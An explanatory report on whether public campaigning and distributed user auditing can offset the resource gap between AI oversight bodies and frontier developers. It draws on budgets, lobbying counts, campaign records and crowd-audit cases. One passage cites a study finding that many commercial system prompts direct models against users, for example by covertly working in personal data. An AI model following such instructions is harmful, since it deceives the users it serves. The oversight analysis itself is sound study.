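# Whether Broad Public Engagement Can Offset Resource Gaps in AI Oversight

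## What overseeing AI developers requires, and how unequal the resources are

AI oversight means finding out what AI developers and their systems do, judging it, and being able to make the developers change it. The companies being overseen are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Governments run specialist oversight bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. Independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR test models by agreement with the companies. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users examine whatever is publicly available.

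Each of these overseers has less money, fewer skilled staff, less computing power and less inside knowledge than the companies it watches. Public engagement might narrow this resource gap, because people outside the companies and the state's expert bodies can vote, campaign, protest, boycott, complain, or test the systems themselves. How far it can do so depends largely on which resource is missing, and opinions differ. Some people expect public pressure to overcome the companies' financial advantage. Others hope that thousands of outside testers will notice what a few experts miss. Sceptics think that only a small number of well-equipped overseers with inside access can do the job.

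### Authority, access and capacity

An overseer needs authority to demand changes, access to information, and capacity, which covers money, staff and computing power. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and concludes that auditors need capacity, competence and access. Competence there means staff expertise, which this report counts as part of capacity. The paper doesn't list authority, but it advises regulators to tie audit results to enforcement, which is nearly the same requirement.

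The American road-safety regulator crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national standards. American oversight of AI models depends instead on the consent of developers, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* recounted in November 2026. Under President Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new testing center. In September 2026, President Trump asked them to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The center, CAISI, does not yet have a statute of its own, but a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but that would not in itself give it the power to order developers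 to do anything.

Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, which every paying customer has, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal values, both the numbers fixed by training and those the model computes as it processes a particular input. A company can in effect give this access without handing over a copy of the model, by letting the auditor run any analysis on the company's own machines. Grey-box access lies in between and usually means seeing some documents or internal data under controlled conditions. A black-box tester learns about a behaviour only by hitting on an input that provokes it, while a white-box tester can also search for traces of the behaviour inside the model.

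Stein and colleagues describe another kind of access, "outside the model", which doesn't involve the model's internals. They give usage data and facilities as examples; training records, activity logs and staff interviews also belong in this category. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a human prompting each one), gave AP an example of why this access matters. An agent may book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which someone who checks only the booking would miss. When an agent is deployed, its steps are recorded in a log that outsiders need permission to read. Interviews can also reveal what logs don't record, such as who objected to a release and who overruled them.

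Who gets what follows a fairly steady pattern. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, set out the usual arrangement:

- A company's internal teams have white-box access, and can audit the training process and its data.
- Regulators have something between grey-box and white-box access.
- Trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access.
- Outside researchers, civil society (organised groups that are neither companies nor government) and users have black-box access.

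They add that no one on the list sees everything, since users run into failures that never come up in controlled testing.

The list describes typical access, which is not the same as a right to access. AP notes that the big AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations altogether. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), arguing that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" seems a little strong, because government institutes also test some models. But in practice, an overseer whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a problem of authority as well as access.

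Stein and colleagues roughly estimated how many people a public auditor would need. They took the number of staff who work on audits at existing American regulators and scaled it to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Aviation's 1,800 staff gave an estimate of 600 to 900, and the 1,200 for medical devices gave 100 to 200. The 40 people who audit the cybersecurity of nuclear plants gave 1,250 to 2,000, because the scaling multiplies a small number. Stein and colleagues concluded that a country like the US needs hundreds of auditors, and they assumed that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen.

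These figures deserve some caution because, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, an industry's size may not match the amount of auditing it requires. The estimate also depends on which industries AI resembles. The American regulators of telecoms devices and of accounting each have fewer than 30 people working on audits, because private auditors do most of the work under their supervision. The estimate of hundreds of people holds only if AI is more like aircraft and nuclear plants, where the potential harm to third parties is large, the risks are uncertain and the evidence is sensitive. Stein and colleagues believe it is, at least for the most dangerous capabilities, but they would leave much of the work on governance audits and routine benchmark tests to private firms.

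### How large the gap is

This comparison starts with CAISI because the US is home to most of the frontier developers. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most sources use the older name. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it for fiscal year 2026, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the existing base at $11 million and requests $16 million more, with 34 new posts. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a total of $28 million instead of $27 million, apparently because it starts from the 2026 level before an adjustment for inflation.

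NIST has 93 positions for all its AI work, much of which concerns measurement and standards. It does not give a separate headcount for CAISI. Even if all 93 staff tested frontier models full time, the US would fall just short of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues had in mind.

According to the same submission, NIST expects to publish four rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and five in 2029 without the increase, or eight and twelve with it. The center's recent record is worse than these targets, and more money would not obviously have prevented its problems. AP reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House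 had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

The House bill may still bring more money. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. In late November the bill's supporters still hoped to pass it before the new Congress sits in January. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

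Britain spends a good deal more. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. This is consistent with AP's comparison, which found that CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's funding. In October 2026, the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how many years. The sum would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the government's budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents.

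The Treasury's announcement contains another number that gives a sense of scale. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, that is, free use of their systems. The laboratory's task is to detect biological threats, so it is not an overseer of AI companies. Even so, two developers are offering one laboratory, in kind, up to three times what AISI has to spend in a year. (The companies presumably value the credits at the prices they charge, and the real cost to them may be well below that.)

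The Counterfactual, a newsletter whose author wants philanthropists to spend billions on AI politics, collects several figures on the developers' resources. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity with a large stake in OpenAI, holds $180 billion in equity. Most senior machine-learning researchers at the leading companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. NIST's plans for CAISI budget $143,913 or $169,279 for a research scientist, depending on grade, so a company can pay about three to seven times as much. Salaries for all 34 new posts would total just under $5 million a year, enough to hire five to ten senior researchers at the companies' rates.

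Lobbying is easier to count, because American law requires lobbyists to file disclosures. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, searched the House of Representatives' filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centers. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, report that 1,332 people lobbied on these issues in 2022 and that 3,570, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, did so in 2025. Since one lobbyist often works for several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations or their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025.

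| What | Figure | Period | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's equity | $180 billion | 2026 | The Counterfactual, an advocate's essay |
| AI industry's federal lobbying | $105 million | 2025 | The Counterfactual |
| Spending by the CAIS Action Fund, a group that lobbies for AI safety | $310,000 | 2025 | The Counterfactual |
| Federal lobbyists active on AI issues | 3,570 | 2025 | Tanglis and O’Grady, own count from official filings |
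| Lobbyist–client pairings, corporate and other | 5,016 and 1,094 | 2025 | Tanglis and O’Grady |
| UK AISI, annual budget | about £66 million | September 2026 | Mint, an opinion column |
| UK AISI, additional funding | £120 million, period not stated | October 2026 | HM Treasury, self-reported |
| CAISI, existing budget | $11 million | fiscal 2026 | NIST, self-reported |
| CAISI, budget requested | $27 million, with 34 new posts | fiscal 2027 | NIST, self-reported |
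| All AI work at NIST | $56 million, 93 positions | fiscal 2026 | NIST, self-reported |

The foundation's equity is wealth, mostly on paper, while the budgets each cover a single year, so the rows are not all directly comparable. The two lobbying ratios also differ widely. By The Counterfactual's figures, the industry outspent the CAIS Action Fund by about 340 to 1, but that compares a whole industry with one small group. By Public Citizen's count, corporate clients outnumber the rest by less than 5 to 1, but both categories are too broad. The non-corporate clients include universities and unions, which may want many different things from AI law. The corporate clients include hospital suppliers, retailers and Netflix, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the thirty or so clients with the most lobbyists. Public Citizen also counts a lobbyist as working on AI if the subject came up once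 in a year's filings.

The count also misses some lobbying, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out. A filing that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may well concern data centers, and lobbying through the technical proceedings of energy regulators does not appear at all. They also make the stronger claim that the surge of lobbyists has throttled federal regulation, but the count cannot establish this. It shows who is lobbying, and judging whether they get results requires research on lobbying in general.

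The imbalance does not depend on any one of these figures. Even if the lobbying ratio were corrected generously and CAISI got everything it has asked for, the companies would still have far more money and people.

### What it would mean to offset the gap

Many disagreements about public engagement come from mixing up at least three meanings of "offset." Engagement may replace a missing resource, obtain it from someone who has it, or do neither because the lack of that resource limits oversight no matter how many people take part.

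When volunteers' work simply adds to professionals' work, enough volunteers can replace lost staff. Suppose an evaluator employs five testers who each work 150 hours a month, and two of them leave for a frontier developer. The evaluator loses 300 of its 750 monthly hours, which 300 volunteers can replace by giving one hour each. If a volunteer's hour is worth only a tenth of a professional's, the evaluator needs 3,000 volunteers, which is inconvenient but still works. Economists call inputs that add up like this perfect substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of another.

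Now score an overseer from 0 to 10 on each of its three needs, and suppose that the scarcest one sets the result:

$$R=\min(\text{authority},\ \text{access},\ \text{capacity})$$

In the bottleneck case, where the lowest score sets the result, an overseer with 6 for authority, 2 for access and 5 for capacity achieves 2. If volunteers doubled its capacity to 10, the result would still be 2, even with a thousand times as many volunteers.

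Suppose the same volunteers instead write to their representatives, and a law follows that makes the developer open its training records to the overseer. Access rises from 2 to 6, and the result rises to 5. The volunteers did not need to read the records themselves, because they obtained access for someone who could use it. The result stops at 5 because capacity is now the scarcest input. Gaining one resource often just makes another the limit, so a law that opens the records is worth much less to an agency with nobody to read them.

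In intermediate cases, more testers can make up for less access, but the number needed rises as access falls. Suppose the result is the square root of the product of access and the number of testers. With access at 4, 100 testers produce a result of 20. With access at 1, it takes 400 testers to produce the same result, and with access at zero, the result is zero however many testers there are.

Real oversight probably contains all of these at once, since the rule can differ between kinds of problems. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the advice is in its outputs, where anyone might come across it, so more users mean more chances of finding it. But reading a model's outputs won't reveal that the company released it over the objections of its own safety staff, however many people read them.

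The Counterfactual describes a bottleneck of this sort among the philanthropists who fund much of the independent work on AI safety. It estimates that the field has only 30 to 60 people who decide on grants. Three of them, at the funder Coefficient Giving, handed out $140 million in a year. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, wrote that when his team tripled in size, the amount it granted roughly tripled too, and that he thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if grantmakers' time, not money, had been the scarce input. Hazell's account is an insider's own assessment, so it is not strong evidence, but it suggests that another large donation would have achieved little without anyone to allocate it.

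### The routes by which numbers might help

Law and elections are the most direct way to gain authority, because legislatures can grant it. Legislatures also control public money. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and the British government increased AISI's funding in its own budget. Voters do not test models, but they can help an agency obtain authority and money by choosing and pressing the people who decide whether it may demand records and how many staff it has to read them. Lobbyists also try to influence these decisions, as do super PACs, the American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

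People can also pressure the companies directly, without waiting for a law. That requires leverage, the power to harm someone by withholding what they depend on. Customers can stop paying, and employees can refuse work or leave. A company under enough pressure might open its records, pay for outside evaluations, or admit an embedded evaluator, an independent tester who works inside the company with access the public lacks. But a company can usually take back what it grants voluntarily, so people have to keep up the pressure, or a legislature has to make the concession a legal duty before the pressure fades.

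The third route is information. In distributed auditing, many outside people separately test AI systems and report what they find, so the public does part of the overseer's work. Only on this route could engagement replace a resource outright, because volunteers could do work that overseers cannot afford to hire staff for. Distributed auditing can add capacity, but it relies almost entirely on black-box access. By itself, it cannot give overseers access to training records or make a developer fix anything. Its findings can also help the other two routes, since campaigners can show legislators or customers a documented failure.

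## The case that public pressure can make up for money

Campaigners who rely on public pressure try to draw voters' attention to AI. They don't expect to match the AI companies' spending, but they expect it to count for less once enough voters are following the issue. They disagree a good deal about what to demand and whom to press.

### What the campaigners want

ControlAI, a non-profit that does much of its campaigning in Britain, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, but allow other AI development to continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Andrea Miotti, rejects proposals merely to slow down because he thinks reaching superintelligence later would leave the threat of extinction unchanged. He also wants any national ban to come with an international one.

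PauseAI is a volunteer movement that campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The movement also screened a film for politicians, according to its newsletter article *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

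The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also wants superintelligence prohibited, but only until certain conditions are met. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is more concerned with the power that a few companies already have over workers, markets and governments. A ban on superintelligence would leave most of that power intact.

Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively, want binding safety laws and urge donors to move money from technical research to advocacy. They argue that a company can ignore a good safety technique unless the law requires it. American tax rules favour research, because gifts to a research charity are usually deductible and gifts to a lobbying organisation are not. For a donor whose deduction saves 35 percent of the gift, giving $1 million to research costs as much as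 giving $650,000 to lobbying. These writers think the smaller sum would achieve more, because so few donors pay for lobbying. They claim only that a modest amount of money can achieve a lot, not that public pressure can work without any.

### The argument step by step

Put together from these groups' writings, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people already want stricter rules for AI.
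2. The companies get their way while few people are watching, because politicians then hear mostly from lobbyists.
3. Campaigning raises salience, the attention that voters pay to the issue.
4. Politicians who side with the companies now risk losing votes, and executives who resist risk losing customers and staff.
5. To avoid these losses, governments pass rules and companies change what they do.

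Polls support the claim that people want AI oversight. The Future of Life Institute, itself a campaign group, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 and reported the results alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The pollsters presented pairs of opposing statements, which shows which side people lean towards but not what they would give up for it.

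British records show how much more often ministers meet the AI industry than outside groups when few people are paying attention. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all voices from outside the industry had 28. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, as lgonza acknowledges, so the count shows access, not influence. Whether money loses its power as attention rises is a question for research on lobbying.

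Most of the campaigns try to draw public attention, as PauseAI does with its marches and the Future of Life Institute does with its public statement against superintelligence. AI Now's research can also draw attention, and it can give legislators something specific to enact. The forum writers would spend their money on the final step, turning pressure into law. Making politicians fear for their seats is mostly left to voters and to groups that spend on elections, as some did in the United States in 2026.

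ControlAI tries to influence both the public and legislators. ControlAI (2026) reports that it helped produce 14 videos with online creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. It also runs a tool for writing to legislators, which more than 30,000 people in the US and Britain had used to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026. But in its best-known work, which doesn't involve the public, its staff visit legislators and try to persuade them in person.

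### ControlAI in the British parliament

ControlAI's British campaign began in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three full-time advisers wrote to legislators, offered each a briefing on the risk of extinction, and asked those who came to sign a statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one adviser, Leticia García Martínez, had briefed more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. These legislators were divided fairly evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Once legislators had signed, ControlAI asked them to speak publicly and propose amendments.

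The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position and does not mention a ban. Its signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held over 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 of them from members of the UK Parliament. Nearly half of the people who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. The British total has barely moved since. In July, Ahmed (2026) put it at more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, and the group's website, *Superintelligent AI*, gives the same figure. According to the website, the campaign also has more than 30 supporters in Canada, and staff have briefed over 400 legislators in four countries.

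To judge whether this is impressive, lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. The comparison was made by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The members disclose these ties. The ranking also depends on which politicians are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won over 87 members of the Commons in about a year. ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster are split almost equally between the two houses, so it won over about 46 members of the Commons in sixteen months. But the People's Pledge started with a sympathetic press and a much more familiar cause.

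Little of the recruitment came from public pressure. ControlAI says on its website that legislators support it partly because they have received thousands of messages. But lgonza estimates that the roughly 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to only five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two briefings per signature. The emails may have made some legislators readier to accept a meeting. Still, the campaign is much better evidence that a few persuasive people can get a hearing without much money than that large numbers of people can make up for a lack of it.

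Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, another of the eight, comes closer to supporting the argument. From 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their representatives to demand a climate law. Nearly two thirds of the Commons signed a motion of support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff.

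ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the Lords. In March 2026, eleven MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". That wording is almost identical to the opening of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the group had drafted for a legislator to take up.

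Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. The government declined to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading was set for 13 November, but bills of this kind seldom become law without the government's help, and Mondaq thought this one was unlikely to get much further.

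The letter drew fewer signatures than the 93 from Westminster on the milder statement, despite alarming incidents with AI agents over the summer. Some of the statement's supporters may have missed the letter, and others probably never wanted a ban. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which is a surprising goal for someone campaigning against superintelligence.

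Burnham has since moved partway toward the campaign's position. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and called for agreement on four guardrails, including openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The four do not include a ban. He attributed his concern to recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. The campaign may have helped, since ControlAI had briefed his predecessor's office or his own at some point and the letter had asked for action at the G20. It is hard to tell how much, because the technology itself was also a reason for concern.

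### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute aimed at a wider audience. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, which makes it easier to sign but harder to turn into law.

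The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute had over 15,000 signatures on launch day, 22 October. The total passed 50,000 that autumn, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

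The institute intended its online petition to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that others know it too. A legislator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a petition signed by both Bannon and Rice makes speaking up safer. ControlAI's list of parliamentarians works in the same way. Both make opposing the companies less risky, though they do little to punish politicians who side with them.

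### Borrowing from animal welfare

Some advocates would rather press companies directly, following the campaigns that persuaded food businesses to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A small permanent staff picks one company and makes one demand, usually a public pledge with a deadline. If a private request fails, the group adds pressure in stages, with petitions, then advertisements, then protests outside the company's shops. When the company signs, the group stops the pressure and moves on to a competitor, which now has to explain why it can't do the same. Someone still has to check that the first company keeps its word, because a pledge with a distant deadline doesn't immediately change anything for the hens.

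A company gives in to a campaign when it expects resisting to cost more than conceding. Suppose a restaurant chain would spend an extra $2 million on cage-free eggs but expects a campaign to cost it $3 million in lost customers and management time. The chain will agree to switch. An AI developer that expected to lose $500 million by delaying a new model would resist the same campaign, and activists would have to do more than 160 times as much damage to make it agree to the delay.

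Egg pledges are also easy to check, since inspectors can visit farms and read invoices, whereas outsiders can't easily see how fast a company is training its next model. A House of Commons committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A promise to slow down "if the risks become too great" would mean little under those conditions.

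Competition matters even more. Once most restaurant chains have signed a pledge, suppliers convert their barns and no signatory is at much of a disadvantage. With AI, if four developers slow down, the fifth takes the lead, so each new pledge increases the reward for holding out. This is a good reason to seek a law or a treaty instead of pledges, as ControlAI does.

The model suits smaller demands better, such as letting outside testers in before a release or publishing reports of incidents. Companies give up far less by meeting these demands than by accepting a delay, and outsiders can at least see whether companies have met them. Executives would give up even less by publicly supporting a pause, as PauseAI demands, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti considers such statements useless, and the concessions activists can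 win easily may well not be the ones they wanted.

### Whether shallow support is enough

Critics of this approach say that public opinion on AI is broad but shallow, because people tell pollsters they want strict rules and then vote on other issues. ControlAI largely agrees, writing that awareness of superintelligence "barely exists" and that countries will not bear the costs of preventing it without real understanding. It argues that opinion is shallow because few people have heard the argument, and says that nearly half of the British legislators who hear it sign. This is encouraging for the campaign, but if one meeting can persuade a legislator, a lobbyist may be able to win them back just as easily.

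Campaigners can also reply that they don't need most voters to care deeply. A committed minority can be enough if few voters are equally committed to the other side. So far the minority is very small. The 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tool are fewer than one in 10,000 people in the US and Britain, and PauseAI's London marches have drawn hundreds.

Some on the Effective Altruism Forum think campaigners have chosen the wrong subjects. They say campaigns should start with harms close to home, such as chatbots that endanger children or data centers that raise electricity bills, and then build support for broader oversight. People do seem more willing to turn out for these causes. But their support may not extend to broader oversight, because a law that kept children away from companion chatbots could pass with strong public support and still give AISI no right to inspect a frontier model.

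## The case that many outside auditors can see what a few cannot

Campaigners need documented failures to show legislators, and people who use AI products every day are the most likely to come across such failures. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which users investigated software that seemed to be treating people unfairly. In everyday algorithm auditing, users detect, question or make sense of a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use, and they decide what to test. Distributed auditing includes this as well as crowdsourced audits, in which researchers hire people to carry out small tasks that the researchers have designed.

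### What outsiders know that test teams don't

Developers test for the problems they can think of. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in an image-captioning program, and learned only after its release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Developers can't foresee many uses of general-purpose models, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out, so such surprises are more likely with these models.

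Users also know things about their own lives that a test team may not. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful outputs from the image generator Stable Diffusion. One student, who came from Pakistan, thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until a side-by-side comparison showed that those of "Indian people" were much better in quality. The student reported the difference as unfair. In an earlier trial with 11 users, however, most didn't draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to.

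Outside auditors can also be more independent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gathers evidence from other industries on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An ordinary chatbot user has no auditing contract to lose, although the developer can still close their account.

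Raji and colleagues also note that official testers at NIST evaluated face-recognition software for years without measuring how errors differed between demographic groups. NIST began to do so after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that the error rate for Asian and African American faces could be as much as 100 times the rate for white men's. Joy Buolamwini started Gender Shades because a facial-analysis program could not detect her face. She was also a researcher who knew how to run a proper test. So were several people in Shen and colleagues' 15 cases, which means some of the best "everyday" auditors are experts who happened to be using the product.

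### The arithmetic of many testers

Suppose that n people test a system independently and that each has the same chance p of meeting a particular flaw. Each person misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person meets it is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person's chance p of encountering the flaw is 0.001, a team of 20 has about a 2 percent chance of encountering it, while 5,000 users have about a 99.3 percent chance. Experts are better testers than the public, but to match those users, each member of the team would need a 22 percent chance of encountering the flaw, about 220 times that of an ordinary user.

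The advantage is greater still when a flaw appears only in certain circumstances. If it appears in only one language, which 50 of the 5,000 users speak, and each of those 50 has a 5 percent chance of encountering it, the crowd has about a 92 percent chance of finding it, while a team of 20 in which nobody speaks the language has no chance.

However, if the flaw cannot appear in the public product, p is zero, and no number of testers will find it. This applies to incidents inside a company and to abilities that the developer has disabled in the version it sells.

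The formula also assumes that people search independently. If the 5,000 users form 50 groups and everyone in a group tries the same things, there are in effect only 50 testers, and the chance of finding the first flaw falls from 99.3 percent to about 5 percent. Similar overlap appeared on a small scale among the WeAudit students. Those who looked at more worked examples reported problems at a higher rate (the correlation was 0.77), but many of their reports were close variations on the examples. The tool also showed which topics other students had neglected, and 12 of the 45 said this had nudged them towards those topics.

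AI assistance involves a similar trade-off. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people try to provoke failures in a shopping assistant, both with and without help from AI agents. The help raised the average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. If attempts were independent, a tester would need about 74 attempts without help, or about 20 with it, for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But the agents' suggestions influenced what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts with little change. If thousands of volunteers used the same agents, they might all miss the failures those agents missed.

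A user who meets a flaw must also recognise it and bother to report it. Suppose that one user in 100 meets a flaw, one in ten of those recognises it, and one in ten of those reports it. The useful p is then 0.0001, and 5,000 users have only a 39 percent chance of producing at least one report. Some flaws are especially hard to recognise. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model before a user types anything, from 88 commercial products. About 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One such instruction told the model to work a user's personal information into its answers without explaining that it was doing so. A user who received such an answer would probably notice nothing wrong.

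### What crowds have found

The best-documented case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague and the site's automatic preview showed only him. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Thousands of people joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch but hadn't published its testing method, an omission it called an oversight in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*.

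The posts gave reason to investigate but couldn't show how large the bias was, because people share striking examples and forget dull ones. One user ran a more careful test of 92 trials, which favoured Black faces. Twitter's own researchers then paired photographs of celebrities at random, 10,000 times for each pair of groups. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that the software selected white women over Black men in 63.5 percent of trials. The BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI* gives the overall differences from an even split as 4 percent in favour of white people and 8 percent in favour of women.

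A test of 92 trials has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it could easily miss a four-point bias or even get its direction wrong. Yee and colleagues suggest another reason for the reversal. The user's test had a plain white background, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones, and the software may have favoured contrast. They also checked a complaint that the software cropped pictures to show women's bodies instead of their faces. In samples of 100 pictures of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, mostly because of things like the numbers on sports shirts, so the check didn't support the complaint. The users were right about race, although the bias was smaller than the viral examples suggested.

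Twitter published its results in May 2021 and, according to Good Morning America, concluded that people should do the cropping themselves. Users had noticed the problem and the company had measured it. No regulator ordered the change, so bad publicity was probably the main cause. Publicity is unreliable, though. Owners of small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They won plenty of press coverage and filed many lawsuits but never proved it. Users of Booking.com showed that a hotel given the lowest marks on everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. Hardly anyone noticed, perhaps because the site gave users no way to talk to one another, but it eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

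Shen and colleagues found their cases partly by searching the news and social media, so the collection leaves out audits that nobody heard about. The collection shows that users can find serious flaws, but not what proportion of those flaws they find.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected its reports more systematically. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched. Mozilla received 3,362 reports from 1,662 people in 91 countries, and YouTube had recommended 71 percent of the videos. The rate of regret was 60 percent higher in countries where English is not a primary language, which fits the argument that local users see what a distant test team misses. But people who volunteered may have been unusually suspicious of YouTube.

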